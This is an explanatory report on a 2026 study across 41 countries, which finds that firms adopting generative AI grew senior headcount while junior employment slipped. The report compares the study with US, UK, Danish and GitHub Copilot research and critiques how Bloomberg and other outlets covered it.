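# How the 2026 41-country study of AI and junior hiring was received, and what it implies for career ladders

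## What did researchers already know about AI and junior jobs?

On 21 September 2026 the economists Bharat Chandar, of Stanford University, and Bouke Klein Teeselink, of King's College London, released *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a working paper on how a company's workforce changes after the company starts using generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code and images on request). They found that across 41 countries, junior workers' share of staff falls at these companies, mainly because senior employment grows. Bloomberg covered the paper the same day, in a story that Business Standard ran as *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The finding that companies using AI were adding jobs, but that beginners were not getting them, attracted attention.

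Before they wrote the 41-country study, Chandar had co-written the best-known American study of AI and young workers, and Klein Teeselink had written its closest British counterpart. The new study answers a question that the earlier two left open. Four distinctions help in reading all three.

### Four distinctions

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. AI adoption is a firm's use of generative AI. Two law offices with the same mix of solicitors, paralegals and secretaries have the same exposure, because exposure depends only on the jobs people hold. If one office drafts its contracts with a chatbot and the other forbids chatbots, only the first has adopted AI.

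A firm's junior share can also fall without any drop in its junior headcount. A firm with 30 junior and 70 senior workers has a junior share of 30%. If it hires seven more seniors and keeps every junior, 30 of its 107 staff are junior, or about 28%. If it instead hires nobody and loses three juniors, 27 of its 97 staff are junior, which is also about 28%. The junior share falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but a graduate looking for work would see two very different employers.

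A fall from 30% to 28% is a fall of 2 percentage points, or about 7 percent, since 2 is about 7 percent of 30. Confusing percentage points with percent would overstate or understate the change by a factor of more than three.

Employment counts the people in jobs on a given day, while hiring counts those who join over a period. A firm with 20 juniors might see five leave or be promoted each year and hire five to replace them. If it hires only three one year, it ends that year with 18 juniors. Junior hiring has then fallen by 40% and junior employment by 10%, without any dismissals. If only three juniors had left or been promoted that year, the same cut in hiring would have left junior employment unchanged.

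### Young workers in US payroll data

Much of the debate about AI and junior jobs goes back to August 2025, when Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, all of Stanford, published a study of records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. The data were attractive because the sample was so large. It included at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25, while the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, covers roughly 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

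The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mostly using Eloundou and colleagues' (2024) scores for individual work tasks. Software developers and customer service agents rank high on this scale, and nursing aides rank low. The economists then tracked the headcount of each age group within each exposure group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because they grouped workers by age rather than seniority, "young" includes a 24-year-old team leader but not a 40-year-old trainee.

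The study has gone through three main versions, each with a larger headline number. In the original, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported a 13% relative decline in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. "Relative" means that the figure describes a gap between two groups, which can open even if neither group shrinks. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, explained that the comparison runs within firms: it sets exposed jobs against less exposed jobs at the same employer, so that a company-wide hiring freeze, which hits both, drops out. (Chandar described the 13% there as a decline in entry-level hiring. The paper's figure is for employment, and the firm with 20 juniors shows how far apart the two can be.)

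Three months later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data to September 2025 and put the relative decline at 16%, again after adjusting for shocks to the whole firm. In absolute terms, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers had grown by 6 to 9%.

The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replaced the regression behind its headline measure with a comparison of raw headcounts in November 2022 and June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the rest (89 rather than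 110 for every 100 young workers at the start).

| Version | Data run to | Figure for ages 22–25 | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% relative decline | Young workers in less exposed jobs, adjusted for firm-wide shocks |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% relative decline | Young workers in less exposed jobs, adjusted for firm-wide shocks |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% gap | Young workers in the three less exposed groups, no adjustment |
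| August 2026 method on the earlier data | July 2025 | 15% gap | Young workers in the three less exposed groups, no adjustment |

The 19% figure was calculated differently from the earlier 13% and 16%, so the three don't form a single series. Measured the same way, the gap widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The new measure needs no modelling choices, but it lacks the protection against firm-wide shocks that made the earlier figures persuasive. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that after improvements to the data processing, the firm-adjusted estimates still pointed the same way but became more sensitive to how the regression was set up.

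Across all occupations, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the loss in more exposed work. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap between the most and least exposed occupations opened because employers began hiring young people into them at different rates. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. A significant number of dismissals would have made leaving more common. Base pay showed little sign of a similar split.

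Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners are hit hardest because AI is good at what textbooks and written procedures contain, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at the unwritten know-how that people pick up over years in a job. Their best evidence comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers lost ground in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but the researchers found no such pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. Interest rates would not be expected to produce that difference.

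There are still good reasons to hesitate before blaming AI for the whole gap, and the authors call their results descriptive, not causal. The most serious reason is that education may explain part of it. In a sample of firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The payroll data can't show whether graduate jobs in general had a bad few years or AI most affects the work that graduates do. If it is AI, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

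Timing is another difficulty. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, though by November 2022 the exposed ones had returned to about their earlier relative position. Brookings researchers cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and who think rising interest rates fit the dates better. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid drop in hires at the most exposed firms. Interest rates therefore seem to explain some of the decline, but probably the smaller part.

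The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and it shows a wider gap than national surveys do. The direction of the finding is better supported than the 19% figure.

### Exposed firms in the United Kingdom

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Klein Teeselink made a similar comparison using British job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that measures how two groups change after an event and treats the difference between the two changes as the event's effect. Here the event was the release of ChatGPT, and the groups were firms and occupations with high and low exposure.

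Klein Teeselink built the exposure score from other researchers' ratings of whether AI could cut the time a task needs by about half. An occupation's score is the fraction of its tasks that meet this threshold, and a firm's score is the average of its workers' occupation scores. An accountancy practice therefore scores high and a roofing company low, even if the roofers use a chatbot for all their quotes and invoices.

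Highly exposed firms cut total employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, according to a summary in Comment Central by another King's College London researcher. Given the method, both numbers are best read as shortfalls against less exposed firms, so a firm could contribute to them by growing more slowly than its peers. This study defined "junior" by the level of the post, while the American study used the worker's age.

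The losses were uneven. They came to about 9.4% at higher-paying firms, according to eWeek's *Study Warns AI May Wipe Out 3M Low-Skilled UK Jobs by 2035*. Among low-wage firms and occupations, Klein Teeselink found no real difference between those with high and low exposure, even after ChatGPT. Salaries fell in exposed British firms and occupations, whereas the American payroll records show the adjustment in jobs and hardly at all in base pay.

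The before-and-after pattern is the strongest part of the British evidence. High- and low-exposure firms moved together until ChatGPT appeared, then diverged. Klein Teeselink's data show no sign of the earlier divergence that complicates the American study. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of research on advanced AI, describes the wider literature as mixed. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

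The British decline is better established than its cause. In a May 2026 interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink said that "this could all just reflect uncertainty". On this reading, managers are putting off hiring because they don't know whether they will need as many people in a few years, even though AI has not yet taken over any of the work. Klein Teeselink concluded that the study does not decisively show either that AI is automating work or that it is making workers more useful.

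Junior jobs are unlikely to come back if firms have already automated the work. If firms are instead waiting to see what AI can do, junior hiring could recover or fall further, depending on what they learn.

### The missing measure

Exposure scores cannot separate these possibilities, because a nervous firm that has never bought an AI tool gets the same score as a firm with the same staff that uses one. Both studies measured exposure without establishing which firms had adopted AI, so they could not show whether junior jobs were disappearing at the firms that used it.

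The reason was partly a shortage of data. Chandar complained in October 2025 that adoption had no clear definition. It could mean one employee trying a chatbot once, or a tenth of the staff using it daily. Estimates for US businesses varied accordingly. A Census Bureau survey put adoption near 10%, but it had a response rate of 16% and asked only about AI in the production of goods and services. The payments company Ramp counted its customers' subscriptions to AI services and arrived at about 44%. Chandar knew of only two relevant employment studies outside the United States, Klein Teeselink's and one from Denmark.

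A list of adopters would not be enough either, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company with a full order book may buy AI tools and recruit experienced staff in the same year without one causing the other. The cleanest test Chandar could think of was an experiment in which an AI company offered discounts to randomly chosen firms, preferably in the technology's early days. Chandar and Klein Teeselink had no such experiment for their September 2026 paper, so they inferred adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI, and looked for its effects in the adopters' foreign affiliates.

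## What did the 41-country study measure and find?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink used 1.25 billion job postings to infer which companies had adopted generative AI, and 154 million employment records to follow those companies' staff. Both datasets run from January 2021 to March 2026. They begin almost two years before ChatGPT's release, early enough to show whether adopters were already changing before they had the technology.

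The 41-country study is easy to confuse with an earlier one by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, described in King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). They analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could automate many of the tasks. The 41-country study measures adoption of AI rather than exposure to it, and counts people in jobs rather than vacancies.

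### Finding the adopters

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink use job advertisements to infer which firms have adopted generative AI and when. For example, if a marketing agency advertises for a copywriter who will draft text with a chatbot, that is good evidence that the agency uses generative AI, and the advertisement's date gives a rough idea of when it started. This method works in much the same way across countries, whereas national surveys of AI use differ in their questions and years.

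It also misses some firms that use AI. An accountancy firm whose staff use chatbots all day would look like a firm without AI if its advertisements never mentioned them. Advertisements don't show how many employees use the tools or how often, either.

A more awkward problem is that only firms that are recruiting place job advertisements. The more often a company advertises, the more chances it has to reveal its use of AI, and during a hiring freeze it has none. Measured adoption will therefore tend to correlate with growth even if AI has no effect on employment. If employers also mention AI more often when they advertise for experienced staff, the measure will pick out companies that are recruiting seniors, which is close to the pattern the study reports. The rest of the study's design has to account for this bias.

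Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used a more direct measure. They obtained licence records showing when each of 5,414 multinational firms bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) These records are more precise than job advertisements, but they cover only one product, used by programmers, while job advertisements cover many more kinds of work.

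### Why the study looks at foreign affiliates

Comparing adopters with all other firms would be misleading, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI. Raymond and Dillon found that the firms quickest to buy Copilot had been hiring more people each month before it went on sale. These firms were also larger, with more technical staff and a lower share of juniors.

Comparing adopters' hiring before and after they bought Copilot would be no better, because a slump they shared with non-adopters would look like an effect of their AI tools. Among firms in the same sample that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

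International Business Times' *AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (2026) reports a raw comparison of US firms by Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data. Since late 2022, headcount had grown 27% more at firms using AI than at other firms. Senior employment at the adopters had grown by 31% and junior employment by 6%. The 41-country estimates are much lower, with a 6.7% rise for seniors and a 3% fall for juniors. Different countries, dates and definitions probably account for some of the difference, but a raw comparison, unlike the 41-country design, also includes any growth the adopters would have had anyway.

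To separate the effect of AI from the reasons companies adopt it, Chandar and Klein Teeselink looked at adopters' foreign affiliates, meaning their subsidiaries and branches outside the home country. For example, a German machinery maker might buy AI tools because business in Germany is booming. Its Brazilian subsidiary gets the tools too, but the German boom gives it little reason to hire more Brazilian engineers. If the subsidiary's workforce then changes in a way that those of comparable affiliates do not, AI becomes a more plausible explanation.

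The researchers made this comparison with an event study. It works like the difference-in-differences method in Klein Teeselink's British study, but it lines companies up by the date each one adopted AI instead of by the release of ChatGPT. Suppose the junior share falls from 30% to 27.5% at adopters' affiliates and from 30% to 29.4% at the control affiliates. Subtracting the control group's 0.6-point fall from the adopters' 2.5-point fall gives an estimated effect of a 1.9-point fall.

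Studying affiliates does not rule out every other explanation for a drop in junior staff. A new chief executive might buy AI tools and, as part of the same reorganization, reduce junior staff in every country. The affiliates would then lose juniors at about the time they adopted AI, and in the comparison the cuts would look like an effect of AI even though the chief executive would have made them anyway.

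### What the instrument has to do

Researchers deal with cases like this by using an instrument, which is something that changes whether or when a firm adopts AI but doesn't affect the firm's employment in any other way.

Every firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample already used GitHub to store and manage its code, and reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule fixed before Copilot existed. Lawyers, security staff and buyers are already involved in a review, so adding Copilot then takes less effort than at other times. Some firms therefore adopted it earlier than others because their review came sooner. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

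Across all the reviewed firms, technical hiring fell from about 55 people a quarter to about 51. The review did not affect whether most of these firms had Copilot by then. The whole slowdown must therefore have come from the minority that adopted it because of the review, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring at those firms fell 29%, to about 39 people a quarter.

This reasoning holds only if the timing of reviews was unrelated to how the firms were going to grow, and if reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. Neither condition can be proved outright, but Raymond and Dillon looked for evidence against them. If reviews set off general budget cuts, they should have reduced technical hiring before Copilot was on sale and the hiring of accountants afterwards, but neither happened.

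Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their design an "instrumented event study". They do not name the instrument in their abstract, nor does Bloomberg in its story in Business Standard, but any instrument has to meet the same conditions. In a study of multinationals, an instrument would most likely fail because something pushed a parent company towards AI and separately reshaped its foreign offices. For example, a parent might adopt AI while moving routine work from its overseas branches to one shared service centre. The junior share at the branches would then fall even if the AI had no effect.

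There is a little evidence on how AI affects where firms hire. Raymond and Dillon checked whether Copilot led firms to shift hiring from their home countries to India, their main offshore engineering hub. They found no sign of a shift, and if anything hiring slowed somewhat more in India. This makes it less likely that AI itself sends junior work abroad, but it does not rule out a reorganisation that happens to coincide with adoption.

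An estimate based on an instrument also measures the effect only on firms that adopted AI because of the instrument. Firms that would have bought AI tools regardless don't contribute to the estimate, and they may well use AI differently.

Firms that adopt AI without mentioning it in advertisements can distort an instrumented estimate too. In an ordinary comparison they sit in the control group and make the effect look smaller than it is, but with an instrument they can make it look larger. Suppose the instrument leads 20 firms in every 100 to adopt AI, but only 10 of them mention it in an advertisement. A researcher who attributes the entire change in employment to those 10 will make the effect per adopter look twice as large as it is. This problem mainly affects the size of the estimates and would not turn growth in senior employment into a decline.

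### Separating productivity from tasks

The study's model splits the change in a firm's demand for workers into a productivity effect and a change in task content. The productivity effect applies across the whole firm. If AI makes production cheaper, the firm can sell more and then needs more of every kind of worker. The change in task content differs between types of worker because AI takes over some people's tasks and adds to other people's.

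Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use "task content" to mean how a firm's tasks are divided between people and capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, and they call the resulting loss of work the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines bring work back, which they call the reinstatement effect. In their framework, automation can reduce demand for labour even while it raises productivity.

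Chandar and Klein Teeselink let task content change by a different amount for each type of worker. This is useful because one tool can remove junior work and create senior work. For example, if software starts to summarise case files at a law firm, trainees lose that task. Someone must still check the summaries, and the firm may give that job to an experienced solicitor.

A stripped-down version of the model makes the split easier to see. Assume that the two effects simply add up and that wages stay put:

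- change in senior employment = productivity effect + senior task effect
- change in junior employment = productivity effect + junior task effect

The productivity effect is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the gap between the two task effects, which is 6.7 − (−3) = 9.7 points. The employment figures therefore show how far AI has shifted tasks from juniors towards seniors, but they are compatible with many different productivity effects.

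| If the productivity effect is | Senior task effect | Junior task effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +6.7% | −3% |
| 2% | +4.7% | −5% |
| 5% | +1.7% | −8% |

In the middle row, AI removes work equal to 5% of junior jobs, and the firm's growth adds back 2%. A small fall in junior employment can therefore hide a larger loss of junior tasks, which would become visible if the firm stopped growing. The full model needs more information than this to identify a single row. Its authors call the evidence for productivity gains "suggestive" and the gains modest, so the true split remains uncertain.

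### The results

The findings below are for companies that adopted AI. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes them in words, and the figures come from Bloomberg's story.

| Outcome | Finding | How firmly the authors put it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of staff | Down 1.9 percentage points | Without qualification |
| Senior employment | Up 6.7% | As the main reason for the lower junior share |
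| Junior employment | Down 3% | As the lesser reason |
| Total employment | Modest growth | "Suggestive" |
| Computing and mathematical roles | Up 0.8 percentage points | Not graded in the abstract |
| Seniors in AI-exposed occupations | Shift towards these occupations | Without qualification |
| Juniors in AI-exposed occupations | Shift away from these occupations | Point estimates only |
| Productivity | Modest gains | "Suggestive" |

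Chandar and Klein Teeselink put the change in the mix of staff most firmly. They are more cautious about whether adopters employ more people in total, which only their point estimates suggest. A point estimate is a researcher's single best figure, and economists who use this wording usually mean that the margin of error is too wide to rule out no effect.

Computing and mathematical occupations are among the most exposed to AI, yet they grew at the adopters, which rules out the simple explanation that AI eliminates the jobs it can do. Bloomberg gives the increase in percentage points, so it probably refers to these roles' share of staff. In a company of 1,000, an increase of 0.8 points is about eight people. Within these roles, the balance also shifted towards seniors. The authors write that in exposed occupations, AI is "labor saving for junior workers and labor expanding for seniors".

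The shift away from juniors appeared in many countries, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. A purely local cause, such as a change in British employment taxes, could hardly explain all three. Junior losses were "somewhat deeper" in richer and more digitized economies, so the 3% average may understate the losses in the countries where people have argued most about AI and graduate jobs, though probably not by much.

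The abstract and Bloomberg's story both leave out details that affect how much the 3% should worry a graduate. The most important is whether the 6.7% and the 3% are changes at the adopters themselves or differences from the control group. They are probably differences, because the abstract reports the fall in the junior share relative to comparable affiliates, and an event study normally expresses all its results that way. In that case, junior employment at the adopters may have grown, but more slowly than at the control affiliates.

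Bloomberg describes the changes as happening "over five years", which is roughly the period the data cover. Most of these firms cannot have used generative AI for that long, because ChatGPT had been out for only three years and four months when the data ended.

The definition of "junior" also matters. If it means only the lowest job level, a 26-year-old with one promotion counts as senior. If it includes everyone below management, an engineer with ten years' experience may count as junior. Either way, the 3% may refer to a rather different group from the 22- to 25-year-olds in the American payroll study.

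The abstract and the news story also give no confidence intervals, which show the range of values that fit the data. The 3% fall in junior employment would be fairly secure if the interval ran from −5% to −1%, but if it ran from −7% to +1%, the data would also fit no fall at all.

### The figures in a company of 1,000

If a company has 1,000 staff, 285 junior and 715 senior, a 3% fall in juniors leaves about 276, and a 6.7% rise in seniors brings them to about 763. The company then employs 1,039 people, and its junior share has fallen from 28.5% to 26.6%, which matches the 1.9-point drop in the study.

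Senior growth accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the company's junior share. If the company had added the seniors and kept all its juniors, the share would still have dropped 1.3 points, to 27.2%. This fits the study's conclusion that the decline comes primarily from growth in senior employment.

The same percentages can describe a company that shrinks. Suppose that 730 of the 1,000 staff are junior and 270 are senior. At the same growth rates, the company loses about 22 juniors and gains about 18 seniors, so its total falls to 996. The junior share again drops by 1.9 points, from 73% to 71.1%, and senior growth still accounts for about two thirds of that drop. With these growth rates, total employment rises only if juniors make up less than about 69% of the staff at the start. We therefore can't tell from the published percentages whether adopters grew. Separate evidence on total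 employment points to growth, which would make adopters more like the first company, but this is one of the results the authors call suggestive.

Real estimates may not fit together this neatly, because researchers often estimate each outcome separately and a percentage depends on how they weight the firms. If one affiliate goes from 10 juniors to 8 and another goes from 1,000 to 1,010, the average percentage change is a fall of 9.5%, even though the two affiliates together employ eight more juniors.

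These figures are also a poor guide to beginners' prospects. The first company has 48 more seniors and nine fewer juniors. It might have recruited 48 experienced people from outside and left nine junior posts empty, or it might have promoted 48 juniors and hired 39 beginners to replace them. The headcounts would be the same, but in the second case the career ladder is working well, because 48 people have moved up and newcomers have filled most of the junior posts they left. To tell the two cases apart, one would need to know how many people the company promoted and how many it recruited at each level.

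Hiring can also change a lot when employment changes only a little, as in the earlier example of a firm with 20 juniors. Raymond and Dillon found a 29% reduction in technical hiring but no detectable change in total technical headcount over the first year.

### Other firms and the wider economy

Affiliates of multinationals are unusual employers because they belong to companies large enough to operate in several countries, and evidence from Denmark suggests that size matters. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to identify Danish firms that first used AI in 2023, then followed their monthly payroll records. Because adopters differ from other firms, the economists compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further below their trends than non-adopters had. The entire gap came from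 adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff.

A study of multinationals could easily miss a decline of that kind. A foreign branch may have only 30 employees, but it can draw on its parent's money and customers, unlike an independent firm of that size. The modest growth in the 41-country study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a small local business adopts AI.

Applying firm-level results to whole economies is harder still. Raymond and Dillon point out about their own estimates that a beginner turned away by one company may find work at another, so fewer junior posts at adopters need not mean fewer overall. Growth at adopters can also mislead. Suppose an affiliate that uses AI wins a contract from a rival that does not, and ten senior jobs move with it. If the rival is in the control group, the study records a gap of 20 jobs, although the total number of senior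 jobs in the economy has not changed.

The remaining limit is that the study averages over companies that have used AI for different lengths of time, which can hide a trend. By March 2026, a company that adopted AI in early 2023 had had about three years to reorganise, while one that adopted it in late 2025 had had a few months. If companies reorganise slowly, the effect at those that have used AI longest will be larger than the average. If they stop recruiting juniors while they learn what the tools can do, and later start again, the average will overstate the lasting loss.

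## How did Bloomberg and other outlets report the study?

The study received little coverage. Bloomberg's is the only full news report found in English, Spanish or Portuguese, though there may be reports in other languages. Its figures are consistent with the paper's abstract. But Bloomberg expressed more confidence than the authors did that companies using AI add jobs overall, and it left out the comparison between foreign affiliates, which is the main reason to think that AI caused the changes.

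### Bloomberg's story

Saijel Kishan wrote Bloomberg's story, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard republished at 8:28 a.m. GMT on 21 September. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab had last edited its page for the paper 14 minutes earlier, so Kishan had probably read the paper before its release. The story reports the study's findings but includes no interview with the authors and no comment from other economists.

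Kishan opened by reporting that companies using AI were adding more jobs than other companies, but that the gains "sharply favor senior employees over junior workers". Kishan then gave the main figures: the 6.7% rise in senior employment, the 3% fall in junior employment and the 1.9-point fall in the junior share.

Kishan also quoted the authors' statement that AI is "labor saving" for junior workers in exposed occupations. Economists use this phrase for technology that lets a firm produce the same amount with fewer workers. It doesn't imply that anyone lost their job. The authors are more cautious in the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, where they write only that their point estimates "suggest" a shift away from these occupations among juniors.

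For context, Kishan added the 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported in August. Kishan correctly described it as a shortfall against less exposed jobs, but did not mention that it came from American payroll data. The 19% can't be compared directly with the 3% fall across 41 countries, because the 3% is for junior staff at firms that adopted AI, while the 19% is for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, whether or not their employers use AI. Kishan also left out the reassuring half of the August announcement's title, that there had been no widespread displacement.

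The story then cited a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that young adults in the United States were growing more worried about losing jobs to AI. This is evidence about public opinion, not employment. Kishan ended by saying that warnings from AI executives and employees about the technology's dangers to humans had overshadowed worries about jobs that month. This may be one reason so few other outlets covered the study.

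### ZeroHedge and King's College London

ZeroHedge, a financial news and commentary website, covered the study under the headline *AI Is Creating Jobs... For People Who Already Have Jobs*. It reported that the junior share fell by 1.9% instead of 1.9 percentage points. At a company where 28.5% of staff are junior, the mistake understates the fall by a factor of about 3.5.

The headline is also misleading. Chandar and Klein Teeselink counted people in senior posts, and neither their abstract nor Bloomberg's story covers what those people were doing before. Most probably had jobs, because senior posts require experience, but some may have been unemployed or returning from a career break.

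Even when a new senior post goes to someone with a job, that person leaves a vacancy behind. If the old employer hires from a third company, the vacancy moves there. The chain ends when an employer hires someone who had no job or decides not to fill the post. In the second case, the total number of jobs has not risen. So if AI is creating jobs, some of the benefit must reach people who had no job. But they need not be recent graduates, who could not have applied for the senior post.

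King's College London, Klein Teeselink's university, published its own announcement, *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, last updated on 7 October. According to its summary, employment increases when firms adopt AI because they recruit more people to senior roles "at the expense of juniors". This wording suggests that the new seniors took juniors' places, but most of them could not have. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 staff, there were 48 more seniors and nine fewer juniors, so at least 39 of the additional seniors did not replace a junior. If the company filled the senior posts by promotion, juniors gained the most.

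The word "globally" could also mislead readers into thinking that AI has raised employment worldwide. The study can't show that, because it compares some affiliates with others.

In February, King's College London had publicised the 39-country study, in which job postings fell in occupations where AI could automate many of the tasks. That result and the 41-country study's can both be true, because employers can advertise fewer data-entry jobs while companies that adopt AI hire more experienced engineers. But people who follow the university's announcements might also think its researchers had changed their minds.

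No column or newsletter by an economist about the study has surfaced, and neither author seems to have commented publicly on the coverage.

### Where Bloomberg's story differs from the paper

| Subject | Bloomberg's story | The authors' abstract | Does the difference change the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | Companies using AI add more jobs | "Suggestive evidence" of modest growth | Yes |
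| Companies studied | Companies using AI | Foreign affiliates of adopters, compared with similar affiliates | Yes |
| What grew | Jobs and "overall hiring" | Employment | Yes, for people looking for work |
| Why the junior share fell | No explanation | Mainly because senior employment grew | Somewhat |
| How the researchers identified adopters | No explanation | From job advertisements | Somewhat |
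| Technology | Artificial intelligence | Generative AI | Very little |

Kishan began with one of the findings that the authors are least sure of. A reader who remembers only that companies using AI are adding more jobs will miss the study's strongest result, the fall in the junior share. The headline from King's College London also mentions only the increase in employment. Adding one word, such as "may", could have made either accurate.

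Leaving out the foreign affiliates makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because Bloomberg's readers could not know that the authors had tried to account for growing companies being more likely to adopt AI. It also makes the finding seem to apply to every company that uses AI. Five days earlier, Bonin and colleagues had reported that small Danish companies that adopted AI were falling behind their earlier employment trends, so Kishan's opening sentence is probably wrong about companies like these.

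An accurate opening sentence could have been just as short: "At foreign offices of companies that adopted generative AI, senior headcount grew faster than at similar offices elsewhere, while junior headcount appears to have fallen slightly behind."

Confusing hiring with employment matters most to people looking for work. A workforce can grow while hiring falls if fewer people leave, so a graduate who reads that "overall hiring increased" may expect more vacancies than there are. Kishan also mentioned the 1.25 billion job postings without explaining that the researchers used them to identify which companies had adopted AI, so readers could easily mistake them for the evidence on hiring.

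Kishan had good reason to report that junior employment declined, since the authors use the phrase "junior employment losses". But without the abstract's explanation that the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew, many readers will assume that companies are mostly replacing beginners with software.

The 3% is probably a difference from the control affiliates, but Kishan's phrase "over five years" also makes it sound like a change in the number of juniors between 2021 and 2026.

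## Do other studies find the same shift from junior to senior staff?

Two other studies that identify which firms adopted AI also find a shift away from juniors, in both cases because firms hired fewer of them. In the 41-country study, the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew, but neither of these two studies finds that AI increased senior employment. Studies of job advertisements and graduate unemployment mostly find no separate effect on juniors, and one large study finds that remote work predicts the decline in junior hiring better than AI exposure does.

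### Firms that adopted AI

The closest counterpart to the 41-country study is Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), which used résumés and job advertisements to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", a job building generative AI into the firm's work or running it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up under 4% of the sample but about 16% of employment.

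This definition is stricter than Chandar and Klein Teeselink's. A marketing agency that advertises for a copywriter who drafts with a chatbot would count as an adopter in the 41-country study but not in this one.

Until 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters relative to the rest, and after six quarters the gap was about 9%. Slower hiring caused the gap. Juniors at the adopters became less likely to leave, and these firms promoted slightly more of them.

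Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and its growth did not change after 2022. The junior share falls in both studies, but for different reasons. Under the 41-country estimates, the earlier example company with 285 junior and 715 senior staff would grow to 1,039 people. If it instead lost 9% of its juniors and kept the same number of seniors, it would shrink to about 974. Its junior share would drop from 28.5% to 26.6% in both cases.

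The long-running growth in senior employment is also a reason to be careful with the 6.7% rise in the 41-country study. If multinationals that adopt AI were already adding senior staff faster than others, the 6.7% would include that earlier trend as well as any effect of AI, unless the study's comparison removed it.

The weak point of the American study is the timing of the decline. Junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most companies could have reorganised their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, though they can't test this. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline may prove temporary. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tracked employment from the date of each firm's first integrator advertisement. On that measure, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption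 and was 8% lower after eight quarters. There was no significant difference between adopters and other firms in the two years before adoption.

Raymond and Dillon have stronger evidence about cause because they compare firms by when their GitHub contracts came up for review, not by whether they chose Copilot. If hiring slows first at the firms with earlier reviews, enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference.

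The method would fail if firms planned their purchases around the review, but Raymond and Dillon found no sign of this. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review. Firms with early and late reviews had similar workforces, hiring rates and industries. The early ones were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had signed their biggest customers early in the year, but the results did not change when Raymond and Dillon allowed for different trends at large and small firms.

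The 29% drop in technical hiring was concentrated in junior roles that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced software engineers and hiring into junior technical jobs with less coding held steady. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cuts that share to 52%.

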